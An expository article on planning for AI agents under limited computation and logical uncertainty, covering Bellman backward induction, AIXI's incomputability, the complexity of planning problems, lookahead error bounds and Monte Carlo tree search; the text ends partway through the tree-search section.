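# Planning under bounded computation and logical uncertainty for long-horizon AI agents

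## What a planning agent knows and what it has not yet worked out

Planning, in artificial intelligence and decision theory, means choosing what to do by working out beforehand what the available courses of action would lead to. A chess program plans when it follows a line of moves and replies before it moves, and a software agent built on a language model plans when it drafts the stages of a week's programming before writing any code. The classical theory of planning assumes unlimited computation. Real planners have to stop, usually long before they have worked out everything their model of the world implies, and the longer the plan, the more they leave undone. Research on *bounded computation* concerns how a planner should act under this limit, and research on *logical uncertainty* concerns what it should believe about the questions it had no time to answer.

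### The vocabulary

A courier has twelve parcels to deliver in an electric van. The courier is the *agent*, the one who chooses. An *action* is a single choice, such as driving to a certain address or stopping to charge. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next: where the van is, how much charge it has, which parcels are still aboard, and what time it is. A *world model* is whatever the agent uses to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Here, it is a road map with travel times and a rough idea of how fast the battery drains.

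A *plan* is a fixed list of actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A courier who has only a plan must replan on finding a street closed, whereas a policy already includes an action for that situation.

*Reward* is a number attached to each step, say 1 for every parcel delivered and −5 for a flat battery, and the agent's aim is a large total. Theorists often let later reward count for less, which they call *discounting*. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1, and the agent then tries to maximise

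$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered at the eleventh step counts for $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35 of a parcel delivered at the first.

The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent evaluates the consequences of its actions. It is separate from discounting, which is part of what the agent wants rather than what it calculates. People sometimes confuse the two because both can make an agent look short-sighted. A courier who cares about the last parcel as much as the first (γ = 1) may still plan only two stops ahead and run out of charge at the tenth.

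### Why long plans are hard to evaluate

If an agent can choose among ten actions at every step, there are $10^{30}$ possible plans of 30 steps. A machine that checked a billion plans a second would need $10^{21}$ seconds to check them all, which is about 32 trillion years, or more than two thousand times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times as fast could check plans only three steps longer in the same time. If every action can also turn out in two ways, each step has twenty branches, and the number of possible histories over 30 steps rises to about $10^{39}$.

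These counts exaggerate the difficulty when many sequences lead to the same state, because the agent can evaluate that state once and reuse the result. The Bellman equation allows this reuse by defining a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. But the number of states also grows quickly. Our courier's state includes which parcels are still in the van, so twelve parcels allow 4,096 combinations and forty allow over a trillion.

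None of this comes from ignorance about the world. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that an agent with a perfectly accurate world model may still find it computationally hard to identify the best choice. One of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of places, which is more or less the courier's problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that is certain to choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long to do so, and would therefore lose on time.

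### Empirical and logical uncertainty

The courier can be uncertain in two ways. She may not know whether the bridge is open this morning, which she can't learn from her map. She may also not know which of the 479 million possible orders of her twelve addresses is the shortest, even though the map has all the information needed to work it out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. We know exactly which program the computer runs, but we don't know what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have *empirical uncertainty*, which only an observation can remove. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, and we haven't done the calculation, we have *logical uncertainty*. We don't know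 what a fully specified computation will produce, though thinking alone could settle it.

Empirical and logical uncertainty usually occur together, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. The courier is unsure about the traffic, and also unsure what the traffic would imply for her route if she knew it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case in which an agent knows the true laws of physics and the initial conditions of its universe, but can infer their consequences only very roughly. This agent has no empirical uncertainty about which universe it inhabits, but it is logically uncertain about nearly everything that happens there.

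Ordinary probability theory cannot describe an agent like this, because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs without having to compute it. The assumption follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, in the logician's sense that the first can't be true while the second is false. As Garrabrant and colleagues observe, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The reasoner must therefore give φ the correct probability, either 0 or 1, before doing any arithmetic.

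Uncertainty about an unfinished computation differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes treating them alike as a fallacy that earlier models of limited reasoners tended to build in. The fallacy leads to wrong probabilities. Suppose two computers run the same program, which prints whether a certain digit is even or odd, and both answers seem equally likely to us. The probability that both computers print "even" is one half, because their outputs must match, whereas two fair coins both land heads with probability one quarter. An hour of thought may also be enough to work out the digit, but it would not help anyone predict a fair coin.

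### The simulator problem

A small decision problem with definite numbers makes it easier to compare theories of planning. Call this one the *simulator problem*. An agent must choose between a safe plan and a long plan, on these terms:

- The safe plan pays 0.6 for certain.
- The long plan pays 1 if a certain simulation of 40 steps ends well, and 0 if it ends badly.
- The agent has the simulation's program and its starting state. The simulation is deterministic, so its ending is already fixed, but nobody has run it.
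- Half of similar simulations end well.
- Each step costs *c* to run, in the same units as the payoffs. The agent must run the steps in order and may stop after any of them, so a full run costs 40*c*.
- The state after 10 steps gives a signal of the ending, and the signal is right 75% of the time, whether the ending is good or bad.

The agent's uncertainty here is entirely logical, because nothing is random and there is nothing left to observe. If the agent runs no steps, its natural estimate for the long plan is 0.5, which is less than the safe plan's 0.6, so it takes the safe plan. A favourable signal after ten steps would raise the probability of a good ending to 75%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 25%. Ten steps can therefore change the choice, and whether they are worth 10*c* depends on *c*.

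The 50% probability, assigned even though the ending is already fixed, follows a principle that Garrabrant and colleagues list among the marks of good reasoning about logic and trace back at least to Savage in 1967. When a reasoner has no knowledge that bears directly on a claim, it should go by the rate at which similar claims are true. In their example, a good reasoner should believe with a probability of about 10% that a remote digit of π is a 7. The resulting probability depends on which claims count as similar. Any simulation belongs to many classes at once (runs of this program, runs from this sort of starting state, runs that last 40 steps), and the share of good endings may differ between them. The simulator problem specifies which class to use, but a real agent would have to find the right one for itself.

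The problem also leaves out search. The agent already has a single long plan to examine, where a real planner might have $10^{30}$, so any remaining difficulty lies in evaluating that plan.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a similar problem. One option pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, recommends only calculating the digit and then choosing, but probably nobody will ever calculate it. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 is plainly rational, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that implies this. In the simulator problem, the agent might have the resources to calculate the answer, so it must also decide how much to calculate.

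### Models as standards and models as predictions

Theorists use an idealised agent either as a *standard* for judging how good a decision was or could have been, or as a *prediction* of how real agents will behave. A model may serve one purpose well and the other badly.

A *perfect-foresight planner* is an idealised agent that knows the outcome of every plan open to it and takes the best one. In the simulator problem, it takes the long plan whenever the simulation ends well, which is half the time. No agent can do better, so it is a useful standard for measuring how far other agents fall short. If *c* is so high that running even one step is a waste, a sensible agent takes the safe plan every time. Anyone who used the perfect-foresight planner to predict that agent's choices would wrongly expect the long plan in half of all cases.

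The perfect-foresight planner is limited even as a standard. The rule "take the long plan exactly when the simulation ends well" correctly describes the best possible result, but it is useless as advice to an agent that lacks the compute to run the simulation. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same complaint about the instruction to calculate a remote digit of π. They also doubt that anyone can fully fix this, because they think no theory can tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

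Russell and Subramanian define a *perfectly rational* agent as one that at every instant maximises its expected utility, given the information it has. This ideal is more modest than perfect foresight, because the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs and the agent needn't know how things will actually turn out. But selecting an action takes computation time, and they conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Economists have nonetheless used perfect rationality to forecast the behaviour of people and firms, and Herbert Simon objected that real economic actors have limited time and powers of deliberation. Simon instead studied *satisficing*, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets a preset level of aspiration. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes various real actors, but find in it no general account of how a limited agent *ought*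 to decide. Satisficing therefore works tolerably as a prediction but poorly as a standard, which is the opposite of perfect-foresight planning.

Computational limits can change what kind of behaviour to expect from an agent, though sometimes they may only add noise to ideal behaviour. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of such a change. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When players with unlimited computation repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman's that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines with limited memory, provided their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

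A model that nobody could run can still be useful. Demski and Garrabrant describe a programmer who complains that a theorist's model is intractable. The theorist replies that the model was meant only to help understand something that also holds for things one would run. Demski and Garrabrant mostly side with the theorist, but they caution that the feature that makes a model intractable sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it was meant to explain. In models of planning agents, unlimited computation is an obvious candidate for such a feature.

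### Two meanings of "horizon"

In discussions of AI progress, "horizon" often means something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced a measure that we can call the *task time horizon*. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% task time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 2025 paper put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026 the tasks were no longer demanding enough to measure the strongest systems well. Since then, METR has warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current figures, that measurements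 above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR (2026) describes the figure as the amount of serial human labour that AI systems can replace with a 50% success rate. The figure does not measure how long a system can work on its own. METR adds that the systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

The task time horizon also does not measure how far ahead an agent plans. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where it expects each fix to reveal new problems. An agent might complete such a task by repeatedly looking one fix ahead, and it could hardly plan the whole task at the start, since the later problems would not yet be visible. A chess program, by contrast, may look twenty moves ahead to make a choice that takes a human player five minutes. The task time horizon also depends on abilities that have little to do with planning. METR reports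 that it is 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires reading a computer screen than for software tasks, and gives poor perception as one reason. A system with better perception could have a much longer task time horizon on such work without planning any further ahead.

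## Planning with unlimited computation

The simplest account of planning assumes that the agent has unlimited computation. This assumption is unrealistic, but it gives "the best plan" an exact meaning, and most theories of limited planners start from it and then restrict the agent's computation.

### Working backwards from the last step

The Bellman equation defines the *value* of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it always chooses well. With $n$ steps left, the value of state $s$ is

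$$V_n(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and γ is the discount factor. When no steps are left, the value is zero. The bracket adds what the agent gets now to what it can expect afterwards, and the agent takes the action that makes this sum largest. (The equation leaves out cases in which the outcome depends on how the agent makes its choice as well as on what it does.)

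*Backward induction* solves the equation by starting at the end. Suppose the courier has three steps left in her shift, and at each step she can either deliver a parcel or charge the van. A delivery on a full battery earns 1 and leaves the battery low half the time. A delivery on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten, earning 1 and leaving the battery low. The tenth time the van goes flat, which costs 5 and ends the shift. Charging earns nothing and fills the battery. She doesn't discount, so γ = 1. Her best actions and their values are:

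| Steps left | Battery full | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliver (1.00) | deliver (0.40) |
| 2 | deliver (1.70) | charge (1.00) |
| 3 | deliver (2.35) | charge (1.70) |

With one step left, delivering on a low battery is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Charging is worth nothing because the shift ends before she can use the charge. With two steps left, delivering on a low battery is worth 0.4 plus a 90% chance of another attempt worth 0.4, or 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. She charges instead, because that leaves her with a full battery and one step to go, which is worth 1 (top row). With three steps left and a full battery, she delivers for 1 and then has an even chance of each value in the row above, so the total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.70 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 2.35.

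The finished table is a policy, and filling it in takes little computation because each row depends only on the row above it. The method evaluates two actions in each of six boxes, or 12 evaluations in all. Over 30 steps it would need 120 evaluations, although there would be $2^{60}$ policies, about a billion billion, to choose from.

### Foresight and probabilities

The courier in this example knows the odds of a flat battery but not whether the battery will go flat today. A perfect-foresight planner would know both. Economists assume perfect foresight in models where households know all future wages, prices and taxes, and decide how much to save today accordingly. Engineers make a similar assumption in deterministic optimal control, for instance when they compute a spacecraft's trajectory as though its engines will perform exactly as planned. When outcomes are certain, a fixed list of actions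 is as good as a policy.

Stochastic control assumes only that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. Bayesian decision theory also covers an agent that is unsure of those probabilities. Such an agent assigns probabilities to several hypotheses and updates them as observations come in. An agent that plans this way with unlimited computation can be called a *Bayesian planner*. It is logically omniscient, though it may be wrong about the world.

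In the simulator problem, the perfect-foresight planner and the Bayesian planner do equally well, because the Bayesian planner can run all 40 steps without penalty. Half the time, each takes the long plan and gets 1. Otherwise, each takes the safe plan and gets 0.6. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an agent that runs none of the steps.

The two planners get different results if a hidden fair coin picks one of two starting states for the simulation. Suppose each state independently has an even chance of leading to a good ending. The Bayesian planner runs both simulations. If both end well, which happens a quarter of the time, it takes the long plan and is certain to get 1. Otherwise the long plan has at best an even chance of ending well, so it takes the safe plan. It averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. The perfect-foresight planner also knows how the coin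 fell and still averages 0.8. An agent that neither calculates nor sees the coin gets 0.6. Logical uncertainty accounts for half of the 0.2 gap between this agent and the perfect-foresight planner, and empirical uncertainty accounts for the other half.

### AIXI

A Bayesian planner needs some set of hypotheses to begin with. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, proposed an agent, now called AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable environment. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. If its life lasts $m$ steps, AIXI chooses

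$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The alternating maxima and sums are backward induction again. At the last step AIXI picks the best action for each possible history, then it averages over the percepts that could have led there, picks the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The term ξ is the probability of the future percepts, given the percepts so far and the actions. It comes from a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses:

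$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Each ν is a possible environment, and its weight $w_\nu$ roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Environments that predict the percepts badly lose influence as evidence accumulates. AIXI therefore starts with far less knowledge of the world than the courier has, but it needs far more computation. Merging histories into states kept the courier's table small, but AIXI can't do this because in some of its environments what happens next depends on everything that has happened before.

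No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program did compute them, someone could write an environment that runs the same program, gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program outputs, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first deviation onwards. That environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight $w$. As AIXI follows its own policy and receives no reward, it learns to expect none, and the value it expects from continuing falls below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, because this environment alone would contribute that much. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

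Leike and Hutter then consider a weaker requirement. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program can produce guesses that converge on it, even if nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. AIXI with an infinite future, as originally defined, is not even limit computable. One reason is that it can be harder to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value than to find the better of two unequal ones. Accepting any policy that always comes within some small ε of the best value removes that difficulty. Another reason is that the original definition counted only rewards in histories that go on forever, so the agent would prefer a tiny reward in an environment that continued to a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with a recursive one, much like the Bellman equation, that counts a reward even if nothing follows. With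 both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXI*tl*. It first considers every program up to $l$ bits long and searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the program never overestimates its own future reward. At each decision, it gives every program with such a proof up to $t$ units of running time, then takes the action chosen by the program with the highest estimate. Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* is superior to any other agent with the same limits $t$ and $l$. Its computation time is about $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, this is roughly $10^{301}$ times the running time allowed to each program. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he says that the best conceivable result would be an agent that runs within time $t$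 and matches every other agent that does so. He suspects that no such agent exists and settles for a fixed multiple of $t$, although the multiple, $2^l$, is fixed only in the sense that it doesn't depend on $t$.

### What free computation predicts

Assuming unlimited computation leads to some odd predictions about behaviour. The most obvious is that an agent never gains from extra time to think. A Bayesian planner values an observation if it could change the planner's choice. In the coin-toss version of the simulator problem, a look at the coin is worth 0.1 to the planner, but extra time to think is worth nothing. To an agent that has run neither simulation, however, the results of both are together worth 0.1.

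A planner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from notes. In the theory, a policy is a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action, so the planner always has access to its past observations. It also doesn't need to record conclusions, such as "the northern route is shorter", because with unlimited computation it can derive them again whenever it needs them. If an agent keeps working notes for itself, that is decent evidence that its memory or computation is limited.

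Simplicity has no value to such a planner. It can use a policy with a separate instruction for each of $10^{90}$ situations as easily as the rule "go to the nearest address next", so it would choose the simple rule only if no complicated one did better. An observer may find this hard to check, because complicated plans are sometimes riskier or more expensive to carry out, and the planner would avoid them for those reasons.

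Thinking alone also can't surprise a Bayesian planner with unlimited computation. A chess player may suddenly see that the line she has been counting on loses her queen, although nothing on the board has changed. The planner, by contrast, changes its probabilities only when it observes something, and its policy already includes the response to that observation. The theorems about whether optimal agents would seek power also concern an agent that has finished evaluating its options.

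People violate all of this. They revise plans overnight, keep lists and prefer plans they can remember. The Bayesian planner may still be a reasonable model of what they would do with more time, but it can't explain what they actually do.

### How hard the best plan is to find

Complexity theory measures how much computation the ideal needs by how time and memory grow with the length of a problem's description. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. For problems in NP, a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Researchers generally assume that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems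 have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it.

The courier's three-step problem is a small *Markov decision process*, a planning problem in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best policy is P-complete if the agent can always see the state. This holds for a fixed number of steps, for an infinite future with discounting, and for long-run average cost. Methods like backward induction are therefore efficient, but P-completeness means that splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed up the computation much.

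If the agent only partly observes the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has seen, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis find that an agent most likely could not follow an optimal policy efficiently, even with an arbitrary amount of computation beforehand. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan without observations is just a list of actions, and it is easy to check how well a list does.

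These results measure difficulty relative to the size of a problem description that lists every state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* distinguishes this setting, where the P-completeness result holds, from the more usual one, where planners describe states compactly through variables and the conditions and effects of actions. A problem with 300 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{90}$ states, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the length of the list would take far too long to run.

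Planning from a compact description is hard even with no uncertainty. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a standard format in which each action has *preconditions*, facts that must be true or must be false before the agent can take it, and *postconditions*, facts that it makes true or false. The agent knows the starting state and exactly what each action does. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions, and no precondition requires a fact to be false.

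A plan may be exponentially long, but checking whether one exists takes little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, Bylander's algorithm tries every state as a midpoint and applies the same test to each half. It stores only about $\log_2 N$ states at a time. For a plan of $2^{300}$ steps, that is about 300 states, although the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

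Bylander also found easier cases. If actions can only make facts true and never make them false, the problem is NP-complete. It is solvable in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if they have only positive preconditions and change one fact each. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, an old AI exercise in restacking toy blocks, belongs to the last group and can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the desired stacks. Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding any plan is easy. With no preconditions and two postconditions per action, finding some plan takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete.

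One response to such results is to confine agents to environments where planning is easy. Russell and Subramanian trace this proposal to Levesque and Brachman, and note that Doyle and Patil argued strongly against it. Bylander's easy cases suggest that the restrictions would have to be severe. Driving a courier's van, for example, constantly makes facts false (the van is no longer at the depot, and its battery is no longer full).

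Some planning problems have no general solution. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) show in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no program can always tell whether some plan has a chance of success above a given threshold. Their journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, makes clear that this result requires the number of steps to be infinite or not fixed in advance, and the agent to have only probabilistic information about the state. If the number of steps is fixed or the state is fully visible, the results of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis apply, and the problem is solvable in principle.

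Discounting allows good approximations, although the threshold question remains undecidable. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight, so an agent could ignore it and lose very little. Leike and Hutter use this kind of cut-off to show that a nearly optimal policy is computable when the agent knows the environment, the environment is certain to continue forever, and the discount function is computable. The agent may still be unable to determine whether the best possible value is exactly at the threshold or slightly above it, but this hardly matters to most decisions. Without discounting there is no such cut-off, and Madani and colleagues find that approximating the best chance of success is also undecidable.

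These are all worst-case results. They show that any general method must struggle with some problems of a given kind, but a particular problem may be easy even if it has a vast number of states. The philosopher John Pollock describes such an easy problem in *Against Optimality*. A table holds 300 blocks, and each block has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Pressing a button costs $2, and removing a block earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. The agent has 300 turns, and between turns it may pay $1 to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. A first press has a 55% chance of removing its block, while a second press of the same button has only a 4.5% chance. But a full policy would have to cover more than $10^{744}$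 states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed a few years earlier could solve the problem.

### Pollock's objection to optimal plans

Pollock uses the blocks to support a broader claim, that agents in the real world shouldn't aim for optimal plans. Real agents make local plans, each for a limited purpose, and he argues that local plans have no optimum. For example, suppose an office robot must deliver a copy to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Visiting the first office seems best, but visiting the second and then recharging the battery is better, and visiting the first and then recharging is better still. Since one can nearly always add another worthwhile errand, nearly every local plan has a better rival. If the robot were allowed to adopt only plans without a better rival, it couldn't adopt any.

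Pollock rejects the obvious answer, which is to forbid plans that combine unrelated errands. In his example, a one-ton truck can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, at some risk to its springs, or in two trips. Two trips may well be best, but that plan combines two separate errands, so the ban would exclude it.

An agent would avoid the regress by comparing *universal* plans, which prescribe an action for every situation in the rest of its life, because nothing can be added to them. Pollock objects that nobody could construct such a plan. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings would need an instruction for each of about $10^{90}$ situations. Pollock also notes that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had rejected universal plans because the world is too complex for them.

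The argument from extra errands seems right about local plans, but it doesn't show that the optimum is undefined. A universal plan is a policy in the Bellman equation's sense, and Leike and Hutter show that a best policy always exists if rewards are bounded, the discount function has a finite total, and the numbers of possible actions and percepts are finite. So for complete policies, Pollock's objection is only about tractability. That is a good reason not to instruct an agent to find the optimal policy, but the optimum can still be a standard for judging the policy the agent does find.

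Pollock's own alternative doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty. He would have the agent merge all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, and compare possible master plans by expected value. Thirty plans of ten steps make a master plan with 300 instructions, while a universal plan for the same conditions could need $2^{300}$. But calculating a plan's expected value can still be hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, for partially observed problems with a fixed number of steps, calculating the expected reward of just one small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Keeping the plan small reduces the search but doesn't make the evaluation easy, so an agent that follows Pollock's advice will usually have to estimate its plans' expected values.

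Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI can serve only as an ideal, but they argue that an ideal must be limit computable to guide practical research. This requirement seems sensible as a minimum, but it is weak, because a calculation may converge on the right answer without anyone being able to say how long it will take.

In the simulator problem, the ideal is useful in practice even if no one computes what it would choose. An agent can know without running the simulation that computation with no penalty would raise the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. It can therefore rule out, before starting, any calculation with an average penalty above 0.2.

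## Looking only part of the way ahead

An agent that can't follow every plan to its end can look a few steps ahead and estimate the rest. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s, and engineers use much the same method to control chemical plants and vehicles. The agent needs a *cut-off estimate*, the value it assigns to a state where its lookahead stops. A very short lookahead can be enough if this estimate is good, but a bad estimate can lead the agent to choose badly even after a long lookahead.

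### One action at a time

In *receding-horizon planning*, an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes only the first action, and then plans again from wherever that action led. Suppose the courier from the previous section has a low battery, several steps left in her shift, and a planning horizon of one step. She proceeds as follows:

1. She expands her options. Delivering earns 0.4 on average, and charging earns nothing.
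2. She scores the states where her lookahead stops. She values a full battery at 1, a low one at 0.4 and a flat one at 0.
3. She passes the scores back. As in the previous section, delivering comes to 0.76 and charging to 1.
4. She takes the better action and charges the van.
5. She plans again, now with a full battery.

With a longer planning horizon, her options would form a branching tree, and she would pass the scores back through it by backward induction.

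If the courier instead scored every cut-off state at 0, she would compare 0.4 with 0 and deliver. She would make the same choice every time she replanned, because each new plan would contain the same mistake. Over three steps, starting with a low battery, she would average 1.08, compared with 1.70 for the best policy.

Replanning helps more when the agent's predictions are wrong. Each new plan starts from what happened, so errors in the previous prediction don't carry over. *HaM-World* (2026), which tests a planner that learns its own world model, notes that such a planner never needs an accurate prediction 20 steps ahead, because it observes the real state after every step.

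*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds up the rewards for the next few steps, then adds a learned estimate of the rewards after that cut-off. In one simulated control task, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one step ahead. Planning nine steps ahead eventually worked no better than five, presumably because the learned estimate already covered what the extra steps would have revealed.

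### How much a bad estimate can cost

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by looking only $H$ steps ahead:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^H\epsilon_v + \epsilon_p + 2C}{1-\gamma^H}$$

The loss is the expected discounted reward of the best policy minus that of the lookahead agent. On the right, $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the cut-off estimate for any state, $\epsilon_p$ is how far the agent's search may fall short of the best $H$-step plan, and $C$ covers errors in the world model.

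Take an agent with a perfect model and a perfect search, so that only $\epsilon_v$ matters. Let γ be 0.9 and let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can collect more than 10 in total. If the cut-off estimate may be wrong by 0.5, the theorem gives these limits:

| Planning horizon | The agent loses at most |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.00 |
| 5 steps | 1.44 |
| 10 steps | 0.54 |
| 20 steps | 0.14 |

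With a horizon of one step, the guarantee is almost worthless, but it improves quickly as the horizon grows because discounting shrinks whatever lies beyond it. Without discounting, the guarantee improves more slowly. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a task with a fixed number of steps $N$ and a planner that looks $h$ steps ahead, whose estimates gain an error of up to $\epsilon$ at each update. The loss is then at most $(2N/h)\,\epsilon$. For a task of 40 steps and an error of 0.5, this bound is 40 with a horizon of one step and 4 with a horizon of ten.

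Errors in the world model behave differently. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) writes out the model-error term as

$$C = \epsilon_m\left[\left(\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \dots + (H-1)\gamma^{H-1}\right)R_{max} + H\gamma^H V_{max}\right]$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in the model's next-step probabilities, $R_{max}$ is the largest reward and $V_{max}$ is the largest cut-off estimate. The sum grows with the horizon, since a longer prediction has more chances to go wrong. But if $V_{max}$ is as high as the rewards allow, which is $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, the algebra simplifies, and model error adds $2\gamma R_{max}\epsilon_m/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound at every horizon. In the example above, an error of one percentage point adds 1.8 whether the agent looks one step ahead or twenty. An agent with a short horizon gains no protection, because a wrong prediction leads it to apply its cut-off estimate to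 the wrong state.

So if the search is perfect, a longer horizon never raises this bound. But it is only an upper bound, so an agent's actual loss can rise while the bound falls.

Some tasks require little lookahead. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's *effective planning window* as the smallest number of steps $W$ that an agent must look ahead to be sure of acting optimally. With $A$ actions per step and $T$ steps in the task, an agent can learn to act well from about $T^2A^W$ samples, so each extra step of required lookahead multiplies the number of samples by $A$. The *effective horizon* is roughly the lookahead needed if the agent can estimate the value of the states where its lookahead stops by acting randomly from there. It was shorter than the effective planning window in 82% of the test problems, which suggests that even a crude estimate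 can replace some lookahead.

### Spending simulations unevenly

An agent that examines every action to the same depth spends most of its effort on actions it could rule out quickly. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method first developed for game-playing programs, instead builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state, follows the existing tree to its edge, adds a new state, and estimates the outcome from there, often by choosing random actions until the simulation ends. The program then updates the average result of every action along the path.

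To decide where the next simulation should go, the program gives each action a score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, use this version:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that tried $a$ there. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried.

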